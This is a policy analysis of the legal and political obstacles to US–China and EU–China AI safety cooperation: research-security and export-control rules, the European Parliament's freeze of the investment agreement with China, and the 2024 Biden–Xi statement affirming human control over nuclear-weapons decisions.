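The many sub-agreements are harder to track than the agreement itself. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Timmons Further Investigate National Security Risks* (June 2026), each agency decides which of its sub-agreements to report to the State Department. The committee's leaders asked the Government Accountability Office and the department's inspector general to investigate. As long as agencies have this choice, one could agree with a Chinese ministry to compare AI tests without telling the State Department. Congress might not learn of it either, because it relies on the department for its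 reports.

### Rules for scientists with federal money

In January 2021, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which required agencies to collect standard information about grant applicants' foreign jobs, funding and affiliations. Agencies also had to mandate research-security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding.

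The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further by barring people in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from federally funded research projects. Roughly, this is a scheme in which China or another country of concern rewards scientists who accept improper conditions, such as handing over intellectual property without permission. The Act does not ban ordinary joint papers. The Defense Department also screens basic research grant applicants for risky foreign ties and can require changes or refuse funding. According to *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary by the Association of American Universities, the 2026 defence act calls for an updated list of Chinese universities that conduct military research.

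In May 2026, two Republicans, Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks, announced a bill that would bar federally funded institutions from sharing data, exchanging staff or writing papers with organizations on US restricted lists, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Push Bill to Block China from Accessing American Research Funds* (2026). The bill allows waivers for national security, science or public health, with notice to Congress. An AI safety project might qualify, but its researchers would have to apply before writing a paper together.

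### Theft, prosecutions and lost research

Supporters of these rules can point to serious crimes. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. He and his associates had a Chinese university invite one of the company's engineers to give a talk. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit. Rules on joint research would not have stopped Ding, who copied files from his employer, but Xu's case shows that spies do use academic exchanges as cover.

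Representative Andy Barr, who sponsored the notice bill, told the House that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. That range comes from a private commission whose estimate included counterfeit goods and pirated software, so it is of little use for estimating losses through joint research.

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but several of its best-known cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the cases, but that grouping them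 under that name had fed a harmful perception of bias.

Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists have become less common since 2018, while China's collaboration with the European Union has continued to grow, according to CSIS. The growth in European collaboration suggests that China was not simply withdrawing from foreign science. But the comparison cannot show how much of the American decline was due to prosecutions, because visa restrictions, the pandemic and worsening relations also discouraged contact.

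The National Institutes of Health began investigating grant recipients' foreign ties in 2018. In a sample of more than 113,000 scientists, Ruixue Jia and colleagues used publications from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with partners elsewhere abroad. Scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than the comparison group after the investigations began, especially when papers' impact was taken into account. This is better evidence than a count of joint papers, although other US–China tensions affected the same scientists at the same time.

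Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving will stay. Scientists who speak Chinese and know researchers in China would be especially useful in a joint AI safety project, but they also have the most reason to avoid one.

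### Advice in Brussels, screening in London

The European Union mostly leaves research security to its member states. In May 2024 its governments adopted a recommendation urging one another to set up advice services for universities and to assess the risks of foreign partnerships. The recommendation is not binding and names no country as a threat, though concern about China was an important reason for it.

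Britain screens individuals through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires many foreign students and researchers to get a government certificate before working on sensitive subjects at postgraduate level or above. Chinese citizens need one, while Americans and EU citizens are exempt. A British university that agrees to a joint project with China could therefore have to wait for the Foreign Office to clear its Chinese researchers.

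### How export controls reach knowledge

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or their nationals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets most controls on civilian technology with military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American items, including many items that would not otherwise require one.

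If an American engineer shows controlled technical information to a Chinese citizen in Boston, US law normally treats this as an export to China. This "deemed export" rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. The controls also exclude published information and the results of basic research that scientists are free to publish. Most university science therefore needs no licence, but work that researchers intend to keep secret may need one.

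The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing license applications for some of these chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of a chip to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to keep unauthorized users from renting access.

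### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent more advanced chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the other main changes:

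- Foreign data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.
- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the user is an American-headquartered company and the supplier files monthly reports.
- The government formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip controls that had also covered the weights of some advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training.

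The bureau's statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign of disagreement within the government and questioned whether the bureau had the legal authority for all of the rule. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. It issued the rule even though Congress had not passed that bill. It now maintains that providing this kind of remote access to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

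The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had already called it economic coercion that ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI, which did not depend on chip sales. It would have been harder to keep the dispute separate from an agreement on joint testing, which needs both models and chips to run them on.

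### Can a president trade chips for safety promises?

The 2018 Act lets the executive tighten or relax most chip controls without a vote in Congress, and Trump has already used controls in a bargain with Xi. After the two met in South Korea in October 2025, the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. In return, China suspended new controls on rare-earth minerals. The American suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 unless the government extends it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

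A House bill of August 2025 would have required congressional approval for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The American Institute of Physics' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) lists five co-sponsors for the bill, all Democrats, and no action after its introduction. Congress has more influence through budgets and investigations. Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026) reports that the House voted in January 2026 to give the Bureau of Industry and Security $235 million, an increase of $44 million.

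Beijing may also value chips less as a concession than Americans assume. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending the administration's policy, and low H200 orders do not show that China would refuse a better chip. But selling better chips would help Chinese developers build the systems that a safety agreement is meant to control.

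### Comparing dangerous-capability tests

Suppose an American university institute and an institute in Beijing want to compare their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The table covers the case where the American institute has federal funding.

| What they share | Export controls | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
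| Published methods | No licence | Grant conditions; the Moolenaar–Banks bill, if it passes |
| Unpublished test sets | Depends on the content and the recipient | Grant conditions; secrecy on both sides |
| Online access to an American model | Usually no licence for ordinary use | The developer's own ban on users in China |
| A copy of an unpublished model | No separate control on weights, but limits on recipients remain | The developer's trade secrets |

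Published methods are the easiest to share. The American institute can send public papers and test code to Beijing without a licence, even if its partner is on the Entity List. It may still be unable to pay for the partner's share of the work, because some agencies restrict passing grant money to foreign collaborators. If the Moolenaar–Banks bill became law and the partner were on one of the lists it covers, the two institutes would need a waiver to publish their comparison together.

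Researchers keep many test sets secret so that developers cannot train models on the answers. The exemption for published information does not cover these sets. General questions about whether a model deceives its users would probably need no licence if the partner were not on the Entity List. A biology test that explained how to produce a controlled pathogen, or a cyber test containing working attack tools, might need one. The American institute could need the same licence before letting a Chinese doctoral student in its laboratory see the controlled material. If the Beijing partner were on the Entity List, the institute would need a licence to send it almost any unpublished technical file. The Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's leading AI laboratories, to the list in March 2025.

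The institutes could avoid some of these problems by running their own secret tests on an openly published model and publishing only the scores. They would learn whether their tests broadly agreed, but if the scores differed, they would struggle to find out why without seeing each other's questions.

Chinese testers with online access to an American model would send questions and receive answers without obtaining the model itself. The November rule concerns exported chips, so it would probably not apply to a model running in an American data centre. Even if the model ran abroad, a modest set of tests should need far less computing power than 750 advanced chips provide. But answers containing controlled technical information could still need a licence, and the tests are meant to check whether a model will give such answers. The institutes would also need the developer's help, since leading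 American AI companies do not offer their models in China.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send China the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The government never enforced that control, and the November rule removed it. A developer could now find it legally easier to send the weights to an unlisted Chinese institute than to sell the institute the chips to run them. Few companies would risk sending the weights, because the recipient could copy the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the tests ended.

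The choice of Chinese partner could cause further problems. The Commerce Department already restricts American support for Chinese military intelligence. In August 2026, members of both parties urged the administration to ban support for China's civilian intelligence and security agencies as well, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). Those agencies probably have some of China's best experts on AI cyberattacks. China also imposes restrictions. Its 2021 Data Security Law has made it harder for foreigners to work with Chinese data, according to CSIS.

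The Commerce Department could solve part of the problem by creating a licence exception for tests that both governments had approved, with a list of permitted partners and materials. It could do this without a vote in Congress, but a later administration could withdraw the exception just as easily. An exception that Congress wrote into the export-control law would be harder to remove, and the same law could exempt approved safety tests from the limits on research grants.

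## The European Parliament's freeze of the EU–China investment agreement

In May 2021 the European Parliament refused to begin considering the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment (CAI), which the European Union had spent seven years negotiating with China. The agreement has never taken effect. The freeze is the clearest European example of a legislature stopping an agreement with China, and the Parliament did so without voting on the agreement itself.

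### What the agreement contained

EU and Chinese leaders announced an agreement in principle on 30 December 2020. Negotiators had settled the substance, but lawyers still had to finish the text.

China promised European companies easier access to parts of its economy, including electric cars, private hospitals, cloud computing and finance. Some of this access already existed under Chinese law, and the agreement would have made it harder to withdraw. China also agreed not to force foreign investors to hand over technology, and to have its state-owned companies buy and sell on commercial terms. The agreement did not open China's public procurement to European companies, and the two sides postponed rules on protecting investments, for example against expropriation.

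The labour clauses were weaker than the commercial ones. Each side promised to apply the conventions it had already ratified at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. China also promised to keep working towards ratifying the two ILO conventions on forced labour, but with no deadline. If the EU thought China was breaking these promises, it could ask a panel of experts for a public report, but it could not use the agreement's main dispute procedure, which allowed retaliation.

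The European Commission, which negotiates trade agreements for the EU, argued that Europe was already much more open to Chinese investors than China was to European ones. According to *EU parliament freezes China deal ratification until Beijing lifts sanctions* (Emmott, 2021), the agreement aimed to put EU companies "on an equal footing" in China. The United States had obtained trade concessions from Beijing in January 2020, and European companies did not want to fall behind.

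German chancellor Angela Merkel had further reasons to hurry. German carmakers depended heavily on Chinese customers, and Germany's six-month presidency of the Council ended on 31 December. Joe Biden was about to take office, and his incoming national security adviser had publicly suggested early talks with Europe about China's economic practices. Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams EU's confrontational approach after investment deal blocked* (2021) credits "a final push by Germany" for the deal, which surprised many people.

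### Sanctions and counter-sanctions

On 22 March 2021, the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and a security agency over the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China announced its own sanctions moments later. The European Parliament's *Chinese countersanctions on EU entities and MEPs and MPs* (2021) lists the targets:

- five members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and its Subcommittee on Human Rights;
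- three members of national parliaments, from Belgium, the Netherlands and Lithuania;
- the committee of ambassadors from all 27 member states that handles EU security policy;
- two scholars and two think tanks.

China barred the ten individuals and their families from entering the mainland, Hong Kong or Macau, and from doing business with China. The five MEPs came from four political groups that together held most of the Parliament's seats, and whose votes Beijing needed for the agreement. One of the MEPs, Michael Gahler, belonged to Merkel's party.

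On 20 May, the Parliament adopted a resolution on the sanctions by 599 votes to 30, with 58 abstentions. It declared that any consideration of the agreement had "justifiably been frozen" and demanded that China "lift the sanctions before Parliament can deal with the CAI". The resolution left the final decision on the agreement open, so lifting the sanctions would not guarantee consent. It also asked the Commission to consult the Parliament before taking any step towards signing the agreement, and to use the agreement as leverage on human rights.

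Beijing did not back down, and a foreign ministry spokesman called the Chinese sanctions a "necessary and justified response", according to Hong Kong Free Press. In October 2026, the Chinese news site Guancha still described the agreement as a balanced deal, not a favour from either side to the other.

### A refusal to start

When the Parliament passed its resolution in May 2021, lawyers were still revising the CAI, and the Council had not yet asked the Parliament for consent. Before an EU trade or investment agreement can take effect, lawyers revise the text, translators put it into the official languages, and the Council authorizes its signature and then asks the Parliament for consent. The sanctions lawyer O'Kane (2021) pointed out in *EU Parliament passes resolution on the “freezing” of the China investment deal* that the resolution was non-binding, so the Commission could have finished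 the text and the Council could have signed it.

They had little reason to, because the Parliament has no deadline for deciding on consent unless it agrees to one with the Council, so it could have left a signed agreement waiting for years. The majority was also so large that a few concessions were unlikely to rescue the agreement in a vote. Two weeks before the resolution, the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, had said that the Commission was pausing its efforts to win political support for the agreement. An announcement by the Parliament's Greens/EFA group, *China sanctions resolution quote from Reinhard Bütikofer* (2021), described lifting sanctions as a condition for the agreement's "referral", which meant that MEPs did not even want to receive it until sanctions were lifted.

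The American SALT II treaty also never came to a vote, but the president had asked for that delay, whereas the European Parliament imposed this one on an executive that wanted the agreement.

Freezing the CAI was also politically easier than rejecting it. Supporters could vote for the freeze and hope to approve the agreement later, while opponents could hope the freeze would end it. This helps explain why Merkel's Christian Democrats backed the resolution even though she was, according to AsiaNews (2021), the agreement's "real sponsor". The 599 votes for the freeze are strong evidence that MEPs would not consider the agreement while their colleagues were under sanctions, but the vote does not show how many would have voted against the agreement itself.

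### The sanctions go, the agreement stays frozen

On 30 April 2025 the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, announced that China had lifted its sanctions on MEPs, their families and parliamentary committees. The European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs* traces this decision to contacts that Beijing began seeking in September 2024. The announcement did not mention restarting work on the investment agreement. The South China Morning Post expected Beijing to hope for a restart, but DW's *China set to lift sanctions on MEPs in EU 'charm offensive'* (2025) had judged one unlikely a few days before the announcement.

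China had not lifted all the sanctions. Samuel Cogolati, one of the three national politicians, said he was still under sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *China lifts sanctions against European Parliament members*. Reinhard Bütikofer, who had since left the European Parliament, also remained under sanctions, according to The Annapurna Express' *China lifts most EU sanctions, excludes former MEP*. Whether China had met the Parliament's condition therefore depended on which of two Parliament texts one used. The 2021 resolution condemned the sanctions on everyone, including the scholars and think tanks. A later text on China strategy referred more narrowly to sanctions on MEPs and EU institutions, according to European Business Review.

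Official contacts have recovered faster than the agreement. In May 2026, MEPs held their first interparliamentary meeting in China since Beijing lifted the restrictions, and members of the trade committee visited in October. But on 7 October the Parliament voted 454 to 86, with 110 abstentions, for a tougher policy on China. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara aboga por reequilibrar economía con China en "punto crítico"* (2026) reports that the non-binding text again urged Beijing to remove all its sanctions.

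Two weeks later Bernd Lange, who chairs the trade committee, proposed a broad trade deal with China that might revive the CAI's investment provisions. Euronews' *EU should revive talks on broader China trade deal, top MEP says* (2026) still described the pact as frozen. According to Guancha, many people think the two sides would have to renegotiate it. Since 2020, European governments have also become more concerned with protecting their own industries than with investing in China's. The EU's goods deficit with China reached €359.9 billion in 2025, according to Commission data in EconoTimes' *Lange Calls for a Wider EU-China Trade Deal Including Investment* (2026).

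### Did the Parliament defend human rights or itself?

Supporters of the freeze could say that the Parliament was defending human rights and its own independence. A more sceptical view is that MEPs acted mainly because China had sanctioned them. These explanations overlap, because the sanctions were a response to MEPs' criticism of China's human rights record.

MEPs had objected to the agreement before March 2021. In December 2020, two weeks before the deal, the Parliament condemned forced labour in Xinjiang and asked for the investment agreement to include commitments against it. In January 2021, almost 600 MEPs supported a resolution on Hong Kong that criticized the EU for rushing into the deal. They warned that they would consider China's human rights record when deciding on consent. But they did not refuse to examine the agreement in either resolution.

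The May resolution repeated many of these criticisms. It urged China to ratify four ILO conventions, including the two on forced labour, but did not make ratification a condition for lifting the freeze. China could have met the Parliament's formal condition without releasing any prisoners in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch (2021), which itself objected to the agreement's weak protection of rights, concluded that the Chinese sanctions had united MEPs on the subject "like nothing else has".

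MEPs also gave a practical reason for the freeze. The sanctions stopped the human rights subcommittee from working with Chinese experts, which, according to the resolution, "significantly hindered" the Parliament's analysis of the agreement. This obstacle was real but probably not decisive, because the trade committee, which would have led the work, was not on Beijing's list, and MEPs could still have heard from Chinese dissidents, European companies and labour lawyers. Protecting the Parliament's independence was a stronger reason. If the Parliament had approved the agreement while China was punishing five of its members for their opinions, other governments might have learned that they could do the same with few consequences.

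In August 2022 China ratified both forced labour conventions, which was more than the agreement's labour clause required, but the Parliament kept the freeze. Ratification did not prove that forced labour had stopped, so MEPs who cared mainly about human rights had good reason to remain unconvinced. China lifted its sanctions on MEPs in 2025, but the agreement still made no progress toward ratification. This suggests the sanctions were not the only obstacle, although the remaining sanctions and the Commission's loss of interest could also explain the lack of progress.

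The Parliament has reacted similarly to pressure from a democracy. In January 2026, MEPs suspended work on legislation for a trade deal with the United States after Donald Trump threatened Europe with tariffs to gain Greenland. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs to resume work on EU-US trade deal*, they resumed after he backed down and planned to add threats to a member state's territory as a ground for suspending the deal's tariff cuts. That dispute was not about human rights, so MEPs seem willing to stop work on an agreement whenever the other party tries to coerce the EU or its members.

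The sanctions therefore explain the timing and size of the May 2021 vote better than concern about Xinjiang does. Without the sanctions, the Parliament would probably have examined the agreement and demanded stronger labour clauses. It might then have consented, since many MEPs wanted European companies to have better access to China.

### Which AI agreements would need the Parliament's consent?

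The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence shows how the EU handles a binding AI agreement. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and its convention requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed the convention in September 2024 without needing the Parliament's consent, but it does need that consent to conclude the convention and become bound by it.

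The Parliament has this power because the EU signed the convention under its authority to regulate the single market, where the Parliament is a co-legislator. The same authority was the main basis for the EU's AI Act. The convention leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it avoids most subjects on which the Parliament would have no vote.

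The same division would apply to agreements with China. The table shows the likely result for some hypothetical ones.

| Agreement between the EU and China | Would the Parliament have to consent? |
|---|---|
| Each side accepts the other's safety tests for AI products | Yes, as trade and single-market policy |
| AI companies must report serious accidents to both governments | Yes, if it binds the EU on matters covered by the AI Act |
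| Joint research on AI safety under a binding agreement | Probably, because the Parliament helps make law on research cooperation |
| Binding limits on military AI | No, if it concerns only foreign and security policy |
| A non-binding memorandum on sharing accident warnings | No |

Agreements covering both civilian and military risks would be the hardest to classify. A binding agreement on a hotline for AI cyberattacks could fall under security policy if diplomats used the hotline to prevent a military crisis, or under single-market policy if regulators used it to order companies to fix their products. An agreement that set up a permanent joint body would also normally need the Parliament's consent unless it dealt only with foreign and security policy. The Commission and the Council would choose the legal basis, and the Parliament could challenge their choice in the EU's Court of Justice.

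The Parliament brought such a challenge over an agreement with Mauritius on handing over suspected pirates. In 2014 the Court ruled that the agreement belonged to foreign and security policy and did not need the Parliament's consent. But it annulled the Council's decision to conclude the agreement because the Council had informed the Parliament too late. The Parliament would therefore have a right to be informed about a military AI agreement even if it had no vote.

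The Parliament has less control over non-binding texts. The Court ruled in 2016 that the Commission could not sign a non-binding text with Switzerland without the Council's approval, but it gave the Parliament no similar right. National governments can also act on their own, as France did when it issued a joint declaration on AI with China in May 2024. In October 2026 the Commission and China's commerce ministry published a joint statement that included limits on Chinese exports of hybrid cars, according to Steptoe's *EU Momentum For Economic Security Tools Grows* (2026). A similar statement could set up AI accident warnings within days.

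The Parliament might still approve a narrow binding agreement. MEPs consented by 603 votes to 3 to an agreement with China on tariff quotas after Brexit, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *EU-China Agreement*. But few voters follow tariff quotas, and an AI agreement would attract much more attention. If Beijing sanctioned MEPs again while they were considering it, they could refuse to continue, and a dispute about Xinjiang or Taiwan might then delay warnings about an AI accident.

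The Council could reduce this risk by applying the warning provisions provisionally from the date of signature, which the EU treaties allow before the Parliament has consented. The Parliament would then have less power to extract concessions by refusing to start considering the agreement. MEPs would be more likely to accept this if provisional application covered only the warnings, with any model sharing or market opening left until after their vote.

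## The Biden–Xi AI talks and the 2024 statement on nuclear command

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a position their governments had never taken together before. The statement was one sentence in each government's account of the meeting. Congress had no vote on it, whereas the European Parliament had a vote on the investment agreement with China and so could hold it up.

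### From Woodside to Lima

At a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi first agreed to hold AI talks. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they wanted government talks to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) listed AI talks beside a working group on illegal drugs and did not mention AI's risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, called the result a "modest deliverable" because neither side had explained what form the talks would take. Private experts from both countries were already meeting to discuss AI.

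In April 2024 the American and Chinese foreign ministers agreed to hold a first formal meeting on AI. The State Department was also pressing China and Russia to declare, as the United States had, that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists US officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and a Chinese delegation from the foreign and science ministries, the internet regulator, two economic agencies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. It lists no defence ministry for either side, so the meeting was poorly suited to settling anything about nuclear command.

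In separate accounts, both sides called the talks constructive, but the Americans complained about misuse of AI by China and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). The Biden administration held no second meeting of this kind.

That September, at a summit in Seoul, China declined to sign a declaration on military AI that included the principle that humans should control nuclear weapons (AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024)). The declaration also covered many other military uses of AI, so China may have objected to a different part. Two months later, Xi accepted the nuclear principle when he met Biden in Lima, Peru. When reporters asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether China's position had changed, he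 said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024)).

### Comparing the texts

China published two official accounts of the Lima meeting. The table compares them with the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

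| What the leaders affirmed or stressed | American readout | First Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The need to address AI risks and improve safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| The need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The need for prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The first Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), included the nuclear sentence but otherwise mentioned only international cooperation and "AI for good". Less than four hours later, by the ministry's timestamps, its spokesperson released *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which closely matched the American text. Beijing therefore accepted all three points in public, although its main readout omitted two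 of them.

None of these sentences about nuclear weapons mentions AI, and the connection is clear only because each appears in a passage about AI. The state news agency Xinhua made the connection explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), writing that humans "instead of AI" should keep control.

Sullivan called the statement an agreement, but the leaders only "affirmed the need" for human control, which is weaker than promising it. They signed no joint document, did not define human control and set up no way to verify it. The statement was at most a political commitment. The law on reporting such commitments to Congress covers non-binding "instruments", and matching sentences in two press releases probably do not amount to one.

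### Why Biden needed so little authority

The sentence repeated what the United States already claimed to do. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Biden did not have to change any American weapon, plan or budget to comply with the Lima statement. The arms control clause that requires binding limits on American forces to go to Congress did not apply, because the statement was not binding and did not limit any forces.

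Biden also made no concession to Beijing that Congress might have opposed. Xi complained about American controls on advanced chips, and Biden defended them. Because the statement only confirmed existing policy, it would have been in almost any Congress's "win-set", Robert Putnam's term for the agreements that domestic constituents would approve.

Of the two countries, only China changed its position. Six months before Lima, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on its autonomous weapons policy, noted that China's military had not matched the American pledge of 2022. He said human control of nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI (Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Sullivan also made only modest claims for the statement, telling reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear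 weapons to AI and that the two countries had to start somewhere.

Biden never asked Congress to approve the Lima statement, but he was following advice from a commission that Congress had created. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, established in 2018, had recommended that the United States publicly affirm its policy of human control over nuclear weapons and "seek similar commitments from Russia and China".

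### What Congress did about AI and nuclear launch

In April 2023, members of both houses of the U.S. Congress introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". It defined this as human control over which targets to attack and when, where and how to attack them.

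Senator Ed Markey's version had three co-sponsors, all from the Democratic side. The House version had more bipartisan support, with 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors listed in the U.S. Congress record. Neither version became law.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a simpler measure that summer. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which Fox News described as bipartisan, would have directed the Secretary of Defense to ensure that any nuclear launch required meaningful human control. The defence act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023).

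Congress put a policy on nuclear weapons and AI into law on 23 December 2024, five weeks after the Lima meeting, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* first gives Congress's opinion that AI could improve early warning, communications and planning, but must not make critical weapons easier to compromise. It then makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle that only "positive human actions" can carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

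| Text | What humans must control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision | Executive policy, which a president can change |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill (2023) | Targeting and launch | Would have cut off money, but did not pass |
| Lima statement (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Non-binding |
| Section 1638 (2024) | Carrying out the president's decision | Policy in statute, with no spending ban or penalty |

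Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the policy that Biden and Xi had just stated. But section 1638 mentions neither China nor the summit, so Congress approved the principle, not the understanding with Xi. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by an advocacy group that helped draft the section, credits long work with the armed services committees. The provision was a small part of a defence act whose subjects ranged from troops' pay to weapons programmes. As with the Wolf Amendment, probably few members based their vote on it.

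Section 1638 still gives the principle firmer support at home than the Lima statement does, because a president cannot repeal a statute without Congress. Congress has continued to work on military AI since then. In June 2026, for example, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill on the Defense Department's use of AI.

### A quiet reception

The press generally treated the Lima statement as a modest success. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, was more enthusiastic and called it "a big victory" for Biden. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, praised it in *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) as a great achievement at face value, but warned that it was not binding and might not lead to a formal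 agreement.

Democrats in Congress had supported further talks in general terms. Three days before the summit, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, said it was "essential that we not lose the ability to have constructive conversations" as the presidency changed hands (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Krishnamoorthi Statement on Upcoming Biden-Xi Meeting* (2024)). The nuclear statement did not yet exist, so he was not endorsing it.

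The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, took a harder line on China that week. On 14 November he introduced a bill to revoke the permanent normal trade relations that Congress had granted in 2000, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2024). The issue published after the summit led with an item on members taking part in a simulated war over Taiwan. This hostility was toward China's government and trade with it, and should not be counted as opposition to human control of nuclear weapons.

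Hawkish analysts also had other priorities. *Chinese President Xi Jinping Lays Out “Red Lines” in Final Meeting* (2024), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, focused on Xi's warnings about Taiwan and Communist Party rule and predicted that Donald Trump's new cabinet would test them.

Congress seems to have paid the nuclear statement little attention. Some members probably agreed with it, and others may have thought it had too little substance to oppose. A month later, some Republicans protested when Biden renewed the science and technology agreement with China, which involved actual cooperation. If they were silent on the nuclear statement, that shows at most that they did not think it worth opposing. They might still have opposed a more demanding agreement.

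### Information, prestige and proof

Sceptics of AI talks with Beijing worry that American officials will reveal useful information or lend prestige to a government that uses AI for surveillance and repression. To guard against the first problem, officials told reporters before Geneva that the talks would involve no technical collaboration or joint research on advanced AI, and that American technology protections were not up for negotiation, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). The public cannot check what officials said in private, but a one-day exchange of views under those rules is unlikely to have given China much technical help.

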